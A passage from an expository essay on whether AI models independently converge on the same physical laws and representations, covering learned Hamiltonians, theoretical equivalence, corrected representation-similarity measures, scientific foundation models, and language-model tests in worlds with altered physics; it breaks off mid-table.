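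In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) used more general assumptions. Their program only has to predict its own compressed description of the next video frame, not the frame's pixels. They required the program to describe every moment in the same way, and the description to change only a little from one moment to the next. From videos of a real pendulum, the program produced a two-dimensional map of the pendulum's states. The angle varied around the map and the rate of turning varied outwards, as in the textbook picture, except that the map was rotated and reflected.

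A program can also get a law right without determining the scale of its variables. Suppose it measures the position of the spring's weight in pixels, as 50x + 120. The weight now swings around 120 instead of 0, but its acceleration is still −1 times its distance from the centre. *Physics from Video* (2026) considers systems that obey z″ + γ₁z′ + γ₀z = 0, where γ₁ measures friction and γ₀ measures stiffness. It gives conditions under which a video determines both numbers, even though the program's variable represents the physical position only up to an unknown change of variables. The results assume, roughly, that the program's variable depends smoothly on the physical state alone, which is hard to confirm from pixels.

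### When are two theories the same theory?

Philosophers call a theory underdetermined if the data also fit a rival theory. More data can sometimes decide between the two. For example, data on a third body can distinguish Kepler's ellipses from Newton's forces. In other cases, such as the problem from Quine that Wentworth and Lorell start from, no observation can help. We then have to ask whether the two theories are really rivals or the same theory in two notations.

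Quantum mechanics is the standard example, and Fu and colleagues compare their networks to it. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan described atoms with infinite tables of numbers, or matrices. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger described them with waves. These briefly looked like separate explanations, until Schrödinger showed how to get from one to the other.

A quantum version of the spring illustrates the translation. In simple units, the waves for its two lowest energy levels are proportional to e^(−x²/2) and x·e^(−x²/2). If you scale each wave so that its square adds up to 1 over all positions, then multiply the two waves by each other and by x, the result adds up to 0.707 over all positions. In matrix mechanics, 0.707 is the entry in the position table that links those two levels. Every other entry follows from the waves in the same way. Bohr's and Bohm's versions of quantum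 mechanics, by contrast, are usually considered rivals because they disagree about whether particles have definite positions.

The Legendre transform translates between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics. The Lagrangian gives the momentum, p = S_v, and the Hamiltonian is p × v minus the Lagrangian. For the high-speed spring above, the momentum is 0.75 and the Lagrangian is −0.98, so the Hamiltonian is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.98 = 1.43. This matches the energy, 1.25 + 0.18. The method also works in reverse, as long as the velocity can be calculated from the momentum. *Categories and the Foundations of Classical Field Theories* (2015) traces the idea of comparing physical theories by such translations back to the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, who studied this translation in 1968.

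*Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?* (2014) explains a recent, more exact definition of equivalence. Two theories are equivalent if one can translate the models of each into models of the other "and then back, without losing any information", while preserving what the theories predict. Weatherall, who had proposed this definition, now considers it plausibly necessary but not sufficient for equivalence, because a theory's models and the relations between them may leave out some of its structure (*Why Not Categorical Equivalence?*, 2018).

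Even in classical mechanics, it is disputed whether the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian formulations are equivalent. Jill North argued in 2009 that Hamiltonian mechanics needs less mathematical structure than Lagrangian mechanics, and she took this as a reason to think it describes the world better. Erik Curiel replied that classical mechanics is really Lagrangian. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) reports that later work has clarified a sense in which the two are equivalent, but adds that this result depends on choosing the right mathematical representation of each theory.

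### What survives the translation?

On the high-speed spring in Fu and colleagues' experiment, the networks that applied the Hamiltonian rule to velocities disagreed with the Lagrangian networks only because they got the motion wrong. Hamiltonian mechanics itself describes that spring correctly, so the shift in the experiment wasn't a choice between two correct theories.

Translating between a Hamiltonian and a Lagrangian also preserves conserved quantities. A program that only checked whether S stays constant would find an invariant in a network that had learned the spring's Hamiltonian and none in one that had learned its Lagrangian. But one can calculate the energy from the Lagrangian as v × S_v − S. At (0.6, 0.8), this is 0.64 − 0.14 = 0.5, the same as the Hamiltonian.

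Two Lagrangian networks can also learn different functions for the same spring. Adding x × v to the Lagrangian tilts its contour map and changes its value at (0.6, 0.8) from 0.14 to 0.62. The acceleration is still −0.6, and the energy is still 0.5 (0.8 × 1.4 − 0.62). Some of the odd shapes on Fu and colleagues' contour maps may reflect differences like this, which change neither the motion nor the energy.

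In *Symmetries of dynamically equivalent theories*, Gitman and Tyutin prove that the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian forms of a theory also have the same symmetry structure, if symmetries that differ only trivially count as the same. By Noether's theorem, the two forms should lead to the same conservation laws.

The label "energy" is less secure, because two learners that agreed about every motion could disagree about which quantity to call the energy. For two separate, identical springs, the usual Lagrangian is ½v₁² + ½v₂² − ½x₁² − ½x₂², but v₁v₂ − x₁x₂ gives exactly the same motion. Calculating the energy in the usual way gives the total energy for the first Lagrangian and v₁v₂ + x₁x₂ for the second. Both quantities are conserved, and a complete list of invariants would include or imply both.

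Translating one theory into another keeps the number of variables the same if the translation is continuous in both directions. Without continuity the number can change, since all the points on a line can be paired with all the points on a plane if the pairing is allowed to jump. Zhang and Lipson found jumps in the original program's variables, so the program may have used the right number of variables and still failed to preserve which states of the pendulum are close to each other.

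### How a structural realist and a critic would read the results

A structural realist could find these experiments encouraging. The learned functions and variables differed from run to run, but the motions, the conserved quantities and, for simple devices, the number of variables stayed the same. These are the kinds of relations that survived the change from Fresnel's theory of light to Maxwell's. To say more, a structural realist has to side with North or Curiel, or find a structure that both formulations share.

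A critic would reply that every accurate network has to reproduce the motions in the data. The conserved quantities and the number of variables follow from those motions. If we count any two accurate networks as agreeing because someone can translate between them, we guarantee their agreement in advance. Van Fraassen would add that we need to believe only that the networks predict the motions correctly.

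The critic is right about Fu and colleagues' 50 networks, because the measured agreement was mostly about acceleration. The objection is less damaging to Martini and colleagues' result. Their program received only pixels, and it could have predicted accurately even with the pendulum's states scrambled, as the original video program did. Instead, it arranged them as physicists do, helped by fairly general assumptions about time and continuity. But the result covers only a single pendulum, which physicists already understood.

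Fu and colleagues suggest letting each network learn its own coordinates before it calculates the expressions, which would help to settle what the networks' preference for Lagrangians means. A network could then replace velocity with momentum, and the Hamiltonian rule would work for the high-speed spring. If most networks still learned Lagrangians, the velocities that people supplied could no longer explain the preference, although the list of 172 expressions still might. If the networks split between Lagrangians and Hamiltonians, their earlier agreement probably came from the coordinates.

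## Do large scientific models form the same internal picture of matter?

The fifty networks that Fu and colleagues compared had the same design and learned from a few simple systems. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use much larger models, which different groups have trained on different data. These models are too complicated to compare one function at a time, so researchers compare their representations.

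### Counting shared neighbours

Two models may represent the same molecule by lists of numbers of different lengths, and the tenth number in one list need have nothing to do with the tenth in the other. But we can still check whether both models place the same items close together. Nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k nearest neighbours of each item in both models and averages the share they have in common:

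overlap = (1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Here n is the number of items, N_A(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in model A, and the vertical bars denote the number of items in both sets.

Suppose three models encode five liquids and, for simplicity, each encoding is a single invented number.

| Model | Water | Methanol | Ethanol | Benzene | Toluene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
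| B | 0 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 16 |

With two neighbours each, models A and B compare as follows.

| Liquid | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Methanol, ethanol | Methanol, ethanol | 2 of 2 |
| Methanol | Ethanol, water | Ethanol, benzene | 1 of 2 |
| Ethanol | Methanol, water | Methanol, benzene | 1 of 2 |
| Benzene | Toluene, ethanol | Ethanol, methanol | 1 of 2 |
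| Toluene | Benzene, ethanol | Benzene, ethanol | 2 of 2 |

The overlap is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.7. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 2/4 = 0.5 here, so 0.7 is only 0.2 above chance. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.01.

Models A and C have an overlap of 1, although benzene is 4 units from ethanol in A and 11 in C. The measure depends only on which items are nearest, not on how near they are.

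Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure that uses every pair of items, near or far. For each model, it makes a table of how similar each pair of encodings is, relative to the average. It then scores how well the two tables match, from 0 for unrelated tables to 1 for tables that differ only in scale. Rotating all of a model's encodings together doesn't change the score, but stretching them in one direction does.

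### The evidence from 2024

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) predicted in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that more capable networks have more similar representations. They tested this by measuring nearest-neighbour overlap among the representations of 78 vision models. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker models' representations varied more.

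They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They checked whether pictures that were neighbours in a vision model's encoding had captions that were neighbours in a language model's encoding. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. Language models that shared more neighbours with one particular vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

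Huh and colleagues acknowledged that different senses may carry different information, which could stop models from converging completely. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

### Correcting the measures for chance

Maria Brbić, who leads a machine learning laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL, says her group's work began with the question of why two random models that have never seen any data should get a similarity score above zero (EPFL, *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, 2026). In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two ways larger models can get higher scores without being more alike.

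The first is width, which is how many numbers each encoding contains. If two models encode each of n items as d random numbers, their expected CKA is roughly d/(d + n). With 1,024 items, it is about 0.16 for encodings of 200 numbers and 0.8 for encodings of 4,096. The second is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs of layers, and models with 24 and 40 have 960, so the deeper models have more chances of matching well by chance.

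To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each picture went with the wrong caption, and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this hundreds of times and set the threshold at the score that about 95% of the shuffled comparisons stayed below. The corrected score is (observed − threshold)/(1 − threshold), or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. For example, an observed score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

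They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures from the same kind of Wikipedia data. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' ability.

| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias adjustment | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (how well one set of encodings fits the other after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
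| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that after correction the trend in global similarity largely disappears, while the trend in nearest-neighbour overlap survives. "Disappears" is a little strong for correlations of 0.45 and 0.39, but the contrast between the two trends is clear. All 204 pairs also remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. The correction therefore undermines the claim that global similarity grows with ability, but not the claim that some global similarity exists.

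The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how close they were. A version of CKA that uses exact distances between very close items showed no similarity beyond chance for most pairs of models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that capable models converge only on which items are near each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that their contrast between nearest-neighbour overlap and ordinary CKA is ambiguous. Overlap differs from CKA both in being local and in ignoring distances, and either difference could explain why its trend survived.

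### Later tests with pictures and text

Even the trend in shared neighbours depends on how many pictures are compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the trend became much weaker when the collection grew from 1,024 pictures to a million. A small collection may contain only a few pictures of dogs, so two models can agree on a dog's neighbours just by grouping dogs together. In a collection of a million, they have to agree on which of thousands of dogs are most like it.

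*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. But a vision model and a language model still had much less in common than two models of the same kind. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that measured similarity depends on the test items as well as the models, and that researchers haven't agreed on what representations are supposed to converge to.

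Models can also be similar before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models with random weights, but only 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to the models' shared design. Part of it may instead come from the measure, since Gröger and colleagues found that unrelated random networks get high uncorrected CKA scores when they process the same inputs. Either way, an uncorrected score of 0.6 doesn't show that two models have learned the same thing.

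### Fifty-nine models of molecules, materials and proteins

Pictures and captions have no exact laws to discover, but atoms do. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models from several fields:

- **Interatomic potentials** take the positions of atoms and predict their energy and the forces on them. Chemists use them to simulate how molecules and materials behave. There were 34 of these.
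- **String models** read a molecule as text. In the common SMILES notation, for example, ethanol is CCO.
- **Protein models** read a protein's sequence of amino acids or its folded structure.
- **General language models** included versions of DeepSeek and Qwen.

The number 59 somewhat overstates the variety. It includes a random baseline, and nine entries come from three language models, each given three kinds of prompt or input.

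The researchers gave the models up to 50,000 structures from each of several databases and recorded the numbers in the last hidden layer. Their main measure was a version of CKA that compares each structure only with those among its 25 nearest neighbours in both models. They also used distance correlation, a global measure that compares all the distances between structures in one model with those in the other.

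String models, which take text as input, and interatomic potentials, which take coordinates, had noticeably similar representations of small organic molecules. These were less similar than the representations of models with the same kind of input, but more similar than any Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language models. A string specifies how a molecule's atoms are bonded but not its shape. However, these molecules were all close to their most stable shapes, which depend mainly on the bonding, so the two inputs contained much the same information.

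For proteins, sequence models and structure models were nearly twice as similar as the best cases for small molecules. This comparison is the most interesting one for independent discovery, because the sequences come from living things and the structures from laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography. However, the structure models had not learned from structures alone. ProteinMPNN, for example, takes a structure as input but is trained to recover the protein's sequence. Some of its similarity to a sequence model such as ESM2 could therefore come from the sequences that both had learned from.

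### Do better models have more similar representations?

Edamadaka and colleagues tested the interatomic potentials on 1,000 inorganic materials from the OMat24 database. The more accurately a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representation resembled that of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. The researchers take this as a sign that the models are converging on a common representation of physical reality.

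Shared training data could produce the same trend. UMA Medium and many of the other models were trained on OMat24. Training on OMat24 should make a model more accurate on materials from that database and more similar to UMA Medium. But shared data can't be the whole explanation, because the trend also appeared within families of models. For example, larger versions of the model EquiformerV2 were more accurate and more similar to UMA Medium than smaller versions trained on the same data.

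One exception was MACE-OFF, which predicted the energies of the small molecules accurately but represented them differently from the other accurate models. It was trained on a different database, whose energies came from a different kind of quantum calculation. Its representation also differed from that of MACE-MP, a model of very similar design trained on materials. Edamadaka and colleagues think MACE-OFF learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, since the best of the other models does better on a more varied test. They may be right, but MACE-OFF still shows that a model can be accurate on a set of molecules without sharing the other models' representation of them.

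The researchers also estimated each representation's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables needed to describe it. It was about 5 for the small molecules and about 10 for OMat24, and it varied little between most of the specialised models. As with the video programs in the last section, the number of variables was more stable than the variables themselves. But the number rose when the test collection contained more varied structures, so it isn't a fixed property of matter.

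### Agreement that grows as the models fail

Edamadaka and colleagues compared results on two datasets to see how the models handle unfamiliar matter. OMat24 resembles the training data of most of the interatomic potentials, while OMol25 contains molecules, often large and complex, that most of the potentials had not been trained on.

They compared the models using information imbalance, which is based on how each item's nearest neighbour in one model ranks among that item's neighbours in the other. The result is close to 0 if the neighbour usually ranks near the top and close to 1 if its rank is random.

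On familiar materials, the weak models had little in common with one another, and the training data mattered more than the design. For example, an eSEN model trained on the OMat24 database was more like an EquiformerV2 model trained on OMat24 than like another eSEN model trained on a different database.

On unfamiliar molecules, almost all the models did poorly but contained nearly the same information. Their local similarity was lower than on familiar materials, but their global similarity was higher, and they now grouped according to design instead of training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had fallen back on crude representations that leave out important chemistry.

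The models therefore agreed on the overall arrangement more when they understood less. A shared bias explains this agreement much better than a shared discovery does. A similar effect can occur in models' answers. According to The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal picture of matter*, models often give the same wrong answers to the hardest questions on a science benchmark, and the best models agree most.

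### Shared databases, calculations and symmetries

Three features of the interatomic potentials could make them agree whether or not they had found anything real.

The researchers list 30 of the 34 potentials as trained at least partly on one or more of three databases, OMat24, sAlex and MPTrj. These databases also contain calculated energies, not measured ones. The calculations use density functional theory, an approximate way of applying quantum mechanics to materials, mainly in a version called PBE. If PBE gets some kind of material wrong, all 30 will tend to learn the same mistake.

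Many of the models also have rotational symmetry built in, so the energy they predict for a molecule can't change when the molecule is rotated, just as its real energy doesn't. The "conservative" versions of Orb V3 don't have this symmetry built in, but their training penalises them for violating it. Their representations closely resembled those of models with built-in symmetry, while those of the "direct" versions, which had no such penalty, did not.

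Edamadaka and colleagues attribute the difference to the penalty, but the two versions also calculate forces differently. The conservative ones use the slope of the predicted energy, which guarantees that an exact simulation of an isolated molecule would conserve energy. The direct ones predict forces separately, so a simulation can gain or lose energy. We can't tell from this comparison whether the symmetry or the conservation law made the difference, but either way, people had supplied the invariant. The direct versions learned from the same databases without that invariant built in, and they did not arrive at the same representation.

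| Possible cause of agreement | What the researchers did | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Included a random baseline, and used so many structures that chance overlap is only about 0.05% | Shuffled pairings, which matter most for a global comparison on 1,000 small molecules |
| Choice of measure | Compared local and global measures, and varied k from 2 to 2,500 | Little |
| Shared databases | Compared models with the same design and different data, and the reverse | Many equally accurate models with no database in common |
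| Shared calculations | Adjusted the energy errors for differences between two versions of PBE | Models that learned from measurements |
| Built-in symmetries | Compared models with and without them | Versions that differ in only one constraint |
| The elements in each material | Removed their effect from the energy errors | Removing it from the representations |

The last row is easy to overlook. Any model that only counted the atoms of each element would place iron oxides near other iron oxides, so two such models could share many neighbours without representing forces at all.

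### Galaxies in different surveys

Astronomy allows a stricter test because different instruments record the same objects. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) argues that astronomers already know how to reconcile these records in a single physical account, which gives researchers an independent standard to compare the models with.

In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026), Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues gave 36 models images of galaxies from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii. They compared the models' representations of these galaxies with representations based on other surveys, including infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope and spectra, which show how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. In all 139 comparisons, the galaxies represented as most similar to a given galaxy matched more often than chance at some stage of the model.

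This study ran several of the controls that the matter study lacked. The researchers shuffled the galaxies and corrected for having searched many layers for agreement. They also removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift (the stretching of a galaxy's light as the universe expands), and most of the agreement remained. But larger models didn't agree more than smaller ones, contrary to the Platonic hypothesis.

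They then tested whether a rule for reading a physical quantity from one survey's representation would work on another's. They fitted a weighted sum of the representation's numbers to predict redshift. Within a survey, the average R² was 0.503. Applied to the other survey, the same rule gave a negative R² for every model, with a median of −1.43. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than giving every galaxy the average redshift.

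The example of the five liquids shows how this can happen when all the neighbours match. Suppose the liquids have a property whose values, 0, 2, 3, 7 and 8, are the same as their positions in model A. Reading the property directly from the position gives an R² of 1 in A. In C, which has the same neighbours, the same rule gives 14 instead of 7 for benzene and 16 instead of 8 for toluene, and R² falls to −1.46. C still contains the information, since a new straight-line rule fitted to its positions has an R² of 0.97.

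Duraphe and colleagues have shown that matching neighbours don't guarantee that one formula works for both surveys' representations. They haven't shown that the representations contain different physics, because the two could be equivalent up to a change of variables, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are.

Smith and Sourav (2026), in *Gestalt*, combined the representations of galaxies from 22 general-purpose models. On 19 of 21 measures, the combination predicted the galaxies' properties and shapes better than any single model, and it did better when the models had more varied designs. Smith and Sourav think of each model as a noisy view of a common structure. If so, combining the models averages out some of the noise. The models may also have captured different information about the galaxies. Either way, their representations had not yet converged, since combining identical ones would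 add nothing.

### Can similar representations reveal a shared invariant?

A network can track a spring's full state without having a part that computes the energy. Two networks could therefore match perfectly on which states are neighbours even though neither had isolated that invariant.

Nearest-neighbour overlap can also miss an invariant that two models share. Suppose one model encodes three motions by their energies, 1, 3 and 4.5, and the other by the squares of those energies, 1, 9 and 20.25. Both models encode the same invariant, since each number can be computed from the other, but the middle motion's nearest neighbour is the third motion in the first model and the first motion in the second model.

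These measures are therefore better at showing that models organise their inputs alike than that they have found the same law. Researchers could test for an invariant directly by rotating molecules and checking whether the direct models' predicted energies stay the same, or by running long simulations and checking whether the total energy drifts.

Researchers could help find out where the similarity comes from by training some interatomic potentials on ordinary energies, and others on the same structures with energies from an invented force law. They would then give all the models the same new structures. If models from different groups were as similar as models from the same group, the similarity would come from the structures or the models' design, not from the law that determines the energies. If models were much more similar within each group, the similarity would depend on the physics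 they had learned.

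## How much of the agreement comes from human text and human choices of data?

Most of the interatomic potentials in the last section learned from the same few databases, which people had filled with calculations on materials that interested them. Some critics of the convergence hypotheses think people's interests bias nearly all training data in this way. If they are right, agreement between AI systems and human scientists partly reflects what people chose to record.

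### Data that people have filtered twice

People first filter the world through their instruments. Ordinary cameras record roughly the wavelengths human eyes can see, at frame rates that suit human vision, and microphones cover the range of human hearing. People then decide what to photograph, write about and keep. A vision model that recognises cars and a language model that predicts text about cars have both learned from people who drive, photograph and discuss cars, so some similarity between them is unsurprising. The large datasets aren't independent of each other either, because Wikipedia, ImageNet (a collection of labelled photographs) and Common Crawl (a vast copy of the web) all sample what people put on the internet. The critics conclude that models are converging on the human-scale world as people record it, and that learners trained on other data might converge on something else.

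Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would make the data more varied. The critics reply that people chose which regions the satellites photograph and at what resolution, and that medical scans follow the categories doctors use for diagnosis. A model trained on all of these would cover more of what people can measure, but it would still depend on people's choices about the data.

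Theories also influence what people measure. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets near Geneva, partly to find the Higgs boson, a particle their theory predicted. They used the same theory to choose the collision energy and analyse the debris. The critics doubt that anyone would have built the collider without already mostly knowing what they would find.

They also suspect that researchers overestimate how much networks agree, because familiar features are easier to notice. Different image networks learn similar edge detectors, but these are close to the mathematically best way to encode a small patch of an image. Networks also contain units that respond to odd mixtures, such as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and these mixtures differ between models.

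### Results that contradicted the theory

The best reply is that instruments detect things far beyond the human senses, such as infrared light and the spin of a cobalt nucleus, and often produce results that contradict the theories behind them. Theory can guide where physicists look without guaranteeing what they will find. For example, many physicists hoped that the Large Hadron Collider would produce the extra particles predicted by a theory called supersymmetry, but so far they have found none.

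Bisht, Kumar and colleagues give a clear example in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, so it looked the same after a turn of 72 degrees. Crystallographers had a proof that no crystal could produce such a pattern. They assumed that the atoms in a crystal form a repeating grid, which a turn can preserve only if twice the cosine of its angle is a whole number. This allows turns of 60, 90, 120 and 180 degrees, but for 72 degrees the result is 0.618. The proof was correct, but the assumption was wrong for Shechtman's material, whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never exactly repeats. Other scientists were hostile to his result for several years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation.

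This reply rebuts the claim that human data can only yield human theories. It is weaker against the claim that people decide which parts of the world the data cover, and it helps least with language models, which learn mainly from what scientists write about their measurements. Bisht and colleagues argue that scientific publishing favours conclusions over the process that led to them, positive results over negative ones, and ideas that fit the prevailing theory. They suspect that a model trained on the literature of 1982 would have dismissed Shechtman's pattern as an error.

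They also cite evidence that the missing results matter. Paul Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a model partly on failed attempts to make crystals, taken from old, unpublished laboratory notebooks. Its suggestions for making new compounds succeeded more often than those of experienced chemists. Systems trained only on the published successes all lack this information.

### Twelve models with similar ideas

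Bisht and colleagues also compared language models' ideas before anyone had tested them, to see how similar they were. They used 12 models from four providers (Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI) and 102 recent papers, 50 on AI for materials science and 52 on biology. In one task, the models read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out the hypothesis behind them. In the other, they read the full paper and had to propose a new hypothesis that went beyond it. Each model did each task ten times per paper, producing 24,480 one-sentence hypotheses.

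The researchers used another network to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which for lists a and b is

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. The table gives the average similarity between hypotheses about the same paper.

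| Source of the two hypotheses | Materials: recover | Materials: new | Biology: recover | Biology: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked twice | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Two models from one provider | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Models from different providers | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Models should agree when they recover an existing hypothesis, because there is a right answer. Surprisingly, new hypotheses from different providers' models were almost as similar as two from the same model. New hypotheses about different papers had an average similarity of only 0.39 in materials science and 0.30 in biology, so the measure doesn't rate all scientific sentences as alike. Similarity above those baselines was only about a quarter lower in materials science, and about 15% lower in biology, when the hypotheses came from different providers' models instead of the same model.

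The researchers also used the Vendi score to estimate how many distinct ideas a set of hypotheses contains. Two hypotheses count as one idea if they are identical, two if their similarity is 0, and about 1.6 if their similarity is 0.64. For a materials paper, ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models counted as 3.6. For biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

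Nobody had tested the new hypotheses, so experimental confirmation can't explain why the models agreed. The similarity must come from the papers, the instructions or something the models share. Bisht and colleagues suspect it comes from the last stage of training, in which developers reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. But they didn't test any models from before that stage, so the cause could equally be that all 12 models were trained on much of the same text.

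The experiment also lacks a human comparison. Twelve scientists who read the same paper might propose similar next steps too, especially as the instructions asked for a hypothesis based on a gap that the paper identified. The measure may also give a high score to opposite hypotheses, such as "more lithium raises conductivity" and "more lithium lowers conductivity", because they use nearly the same words. Still, the results show that asking 12 models is very different from asking 12 independent discoverers. In the earlier shared-cause calculation, unanimous reports from such models would add little to the report of one.

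### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

Testing a model on altered physical laws shows more directly whether it relies on text. A model that fails to find an altered law may have reported the law of our own world, or a third law that holds in neither world. Only the first error is evidence that human text misled it.

*DiscoverPhysics* has 22 simulated worlds in which particles obey unusual laws. In one, the force between particles reverses direction at regular intervals. Others have invisible particles, an extra dimension or a steady drift in one direction. A language model can place test particles, observe how they move and repeat this for up to 16 rounds. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. To pass, it needs a prediction error below 10% and a score of at least 9 out of 10 for the explanation, which another language model marks using a scheme written by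 people.

The best of the 11 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% with five attempts at each. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%, and four models never passed. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but gave worse explanations than Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers.

The paper doesn't report how often the wrong answers matched our own physics. It prints one sample answer for each of 11 worlds, and eight of these are wrong or incomplete. Only two of the eight give an inverse-square law for a world built on a different law. The others include laws unlike ordinary gravity, such as a force inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5 and a constant push away from the centre.

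One of those two answers may have been right about the force. Its world is a flat plane with a modified gravity equation that has an adjustable exponent. If the exponent is one half, the force is exactly inverse-square, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. Qwen3.5 reported an inverse-square law with a constant of about 0.16, and its predictions were almost perfect, but it scored 5 out of 10 because it didn't identify the modified equation. The other answer looks more like a lapse into familiar physics. In the world with an extra dimension, the force is inverse-square at short distances but weakens more slowly at long ones. gpt-oss-120b proposed an inverse-square law at every distance and added friction, which that world doesn't have.

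The strongest models also did worse than other models on a world whose force was inverse-square. If they had mainly been reciting the best-known force law, this should have been one of their easiest worlds.

Claude Opus 4.7's attempts at the world with the reversing force show another way to go wrong. The strength of the force follows cos(πt/2), so it starts as an attraction, becomes an equally strong repulsion after two time units, and returns to its original value after four. In one run, the model took measurements over long periods, noticed the oscillation and found the law. In another, it guessed early that the force was constant in time and then chose shorter and shorter experiments. After 0.1 time units the force has changed by only about 1%, which is hard to detect when the measurements have 5% noise. The model had filtered its own data, much as the critics say people do, so the data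 it collected could no longer show that its guess was wrong.

### When models bring back our own physics

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Zhang looked for familiar physics in AI models' errors. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts at three worlds. They received 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of what happens in a world, without technical terms, and had to find the rules, write them in a usable form and make predictions. They could not use words such as "mass" or "energy".

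In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of the ordinary law, mass times acceleration, so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pushes it and stops as soon as they let go. Six of the 15 attempts passed every stage. Claude and GPT-5.5 found suitable rules every time, and their failures came from how they rewrote or organised those rules. Gemini failed to find the rules in four of its five attempts, and each time it used the ordinary law instead.

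The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. Six attempts passed here too. The models knew this theory from their training, but mostly as an example of a mistake. One of Claude's answers had a feather falling straight down in an airless chamber, but Aristotle's theory doesn't allow a vacuum. Zhang's rules were strict, though, and Claude also lost marks for writing that it would not assume a feather falls like an iron ball, because this mentioned the modern result, even if only to set it aside.

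In the third, called Decay World, every directly measurable quantity in a closed system loses 1% of its value per second, whether it is the swing of a spring, the temperature of a cup, the spin of a top or the size of an orbit. No attempt passed. The models always predicted the right direction of change, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions had the wrong size. Zhang traces most of these errors to the models' reliance on standard physics. Typically, a model assumed that energy was the quantity that decayed and calculated everything else from it.

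Suppose a spring's swing shrinks from 10 centimetres to 3.7 in 100 seconds, a loss of 1% per second (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). A spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so the energy falls by about 2% per second. A model that applied this 2% rate to the heat in a cup would predict that the temperature falls to 13% of its starting value after 100 seconds, but Decay World's rule gives 37%.

This error matters for the wider question because energy is the best-known invariant in human physics. The models used energy to connect springs and cups in a world that connects them differently. In a world like ours, the same connection would have looked like agreement with human scientists about an invariant.

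The design of Decay World may be partly to blame. If a length shrinks by 1% per second, its square shrinks by about 2%, so measurable quantities can't all shrink at the same rate. A percentage loss of temperature also depends on where the scale puts zero. A model that looked for a single underlying quantity was addressing a real problem with the rule.

Zhang's samples are also small. Claude and GPT-5.5 never reverted to the ordinary force law when inferring the first world's rules, but each had only five attempts. A model that reverted 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not doing so in any of the five (0.55⁵ = 0.05). The answers were also hard to grade. Two language models marked each one, and they disagreed so often in all three worlds that a person had to settle the disputed cases.

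The free-exploration test from October 2026, described at the start, used newer systems and counted a law only if the model's own record supported it. Its scores don't show whether the wrong answers resembled our own laws.

| Test | Successes | Errors that lean towards our physics |
|---|---|---|
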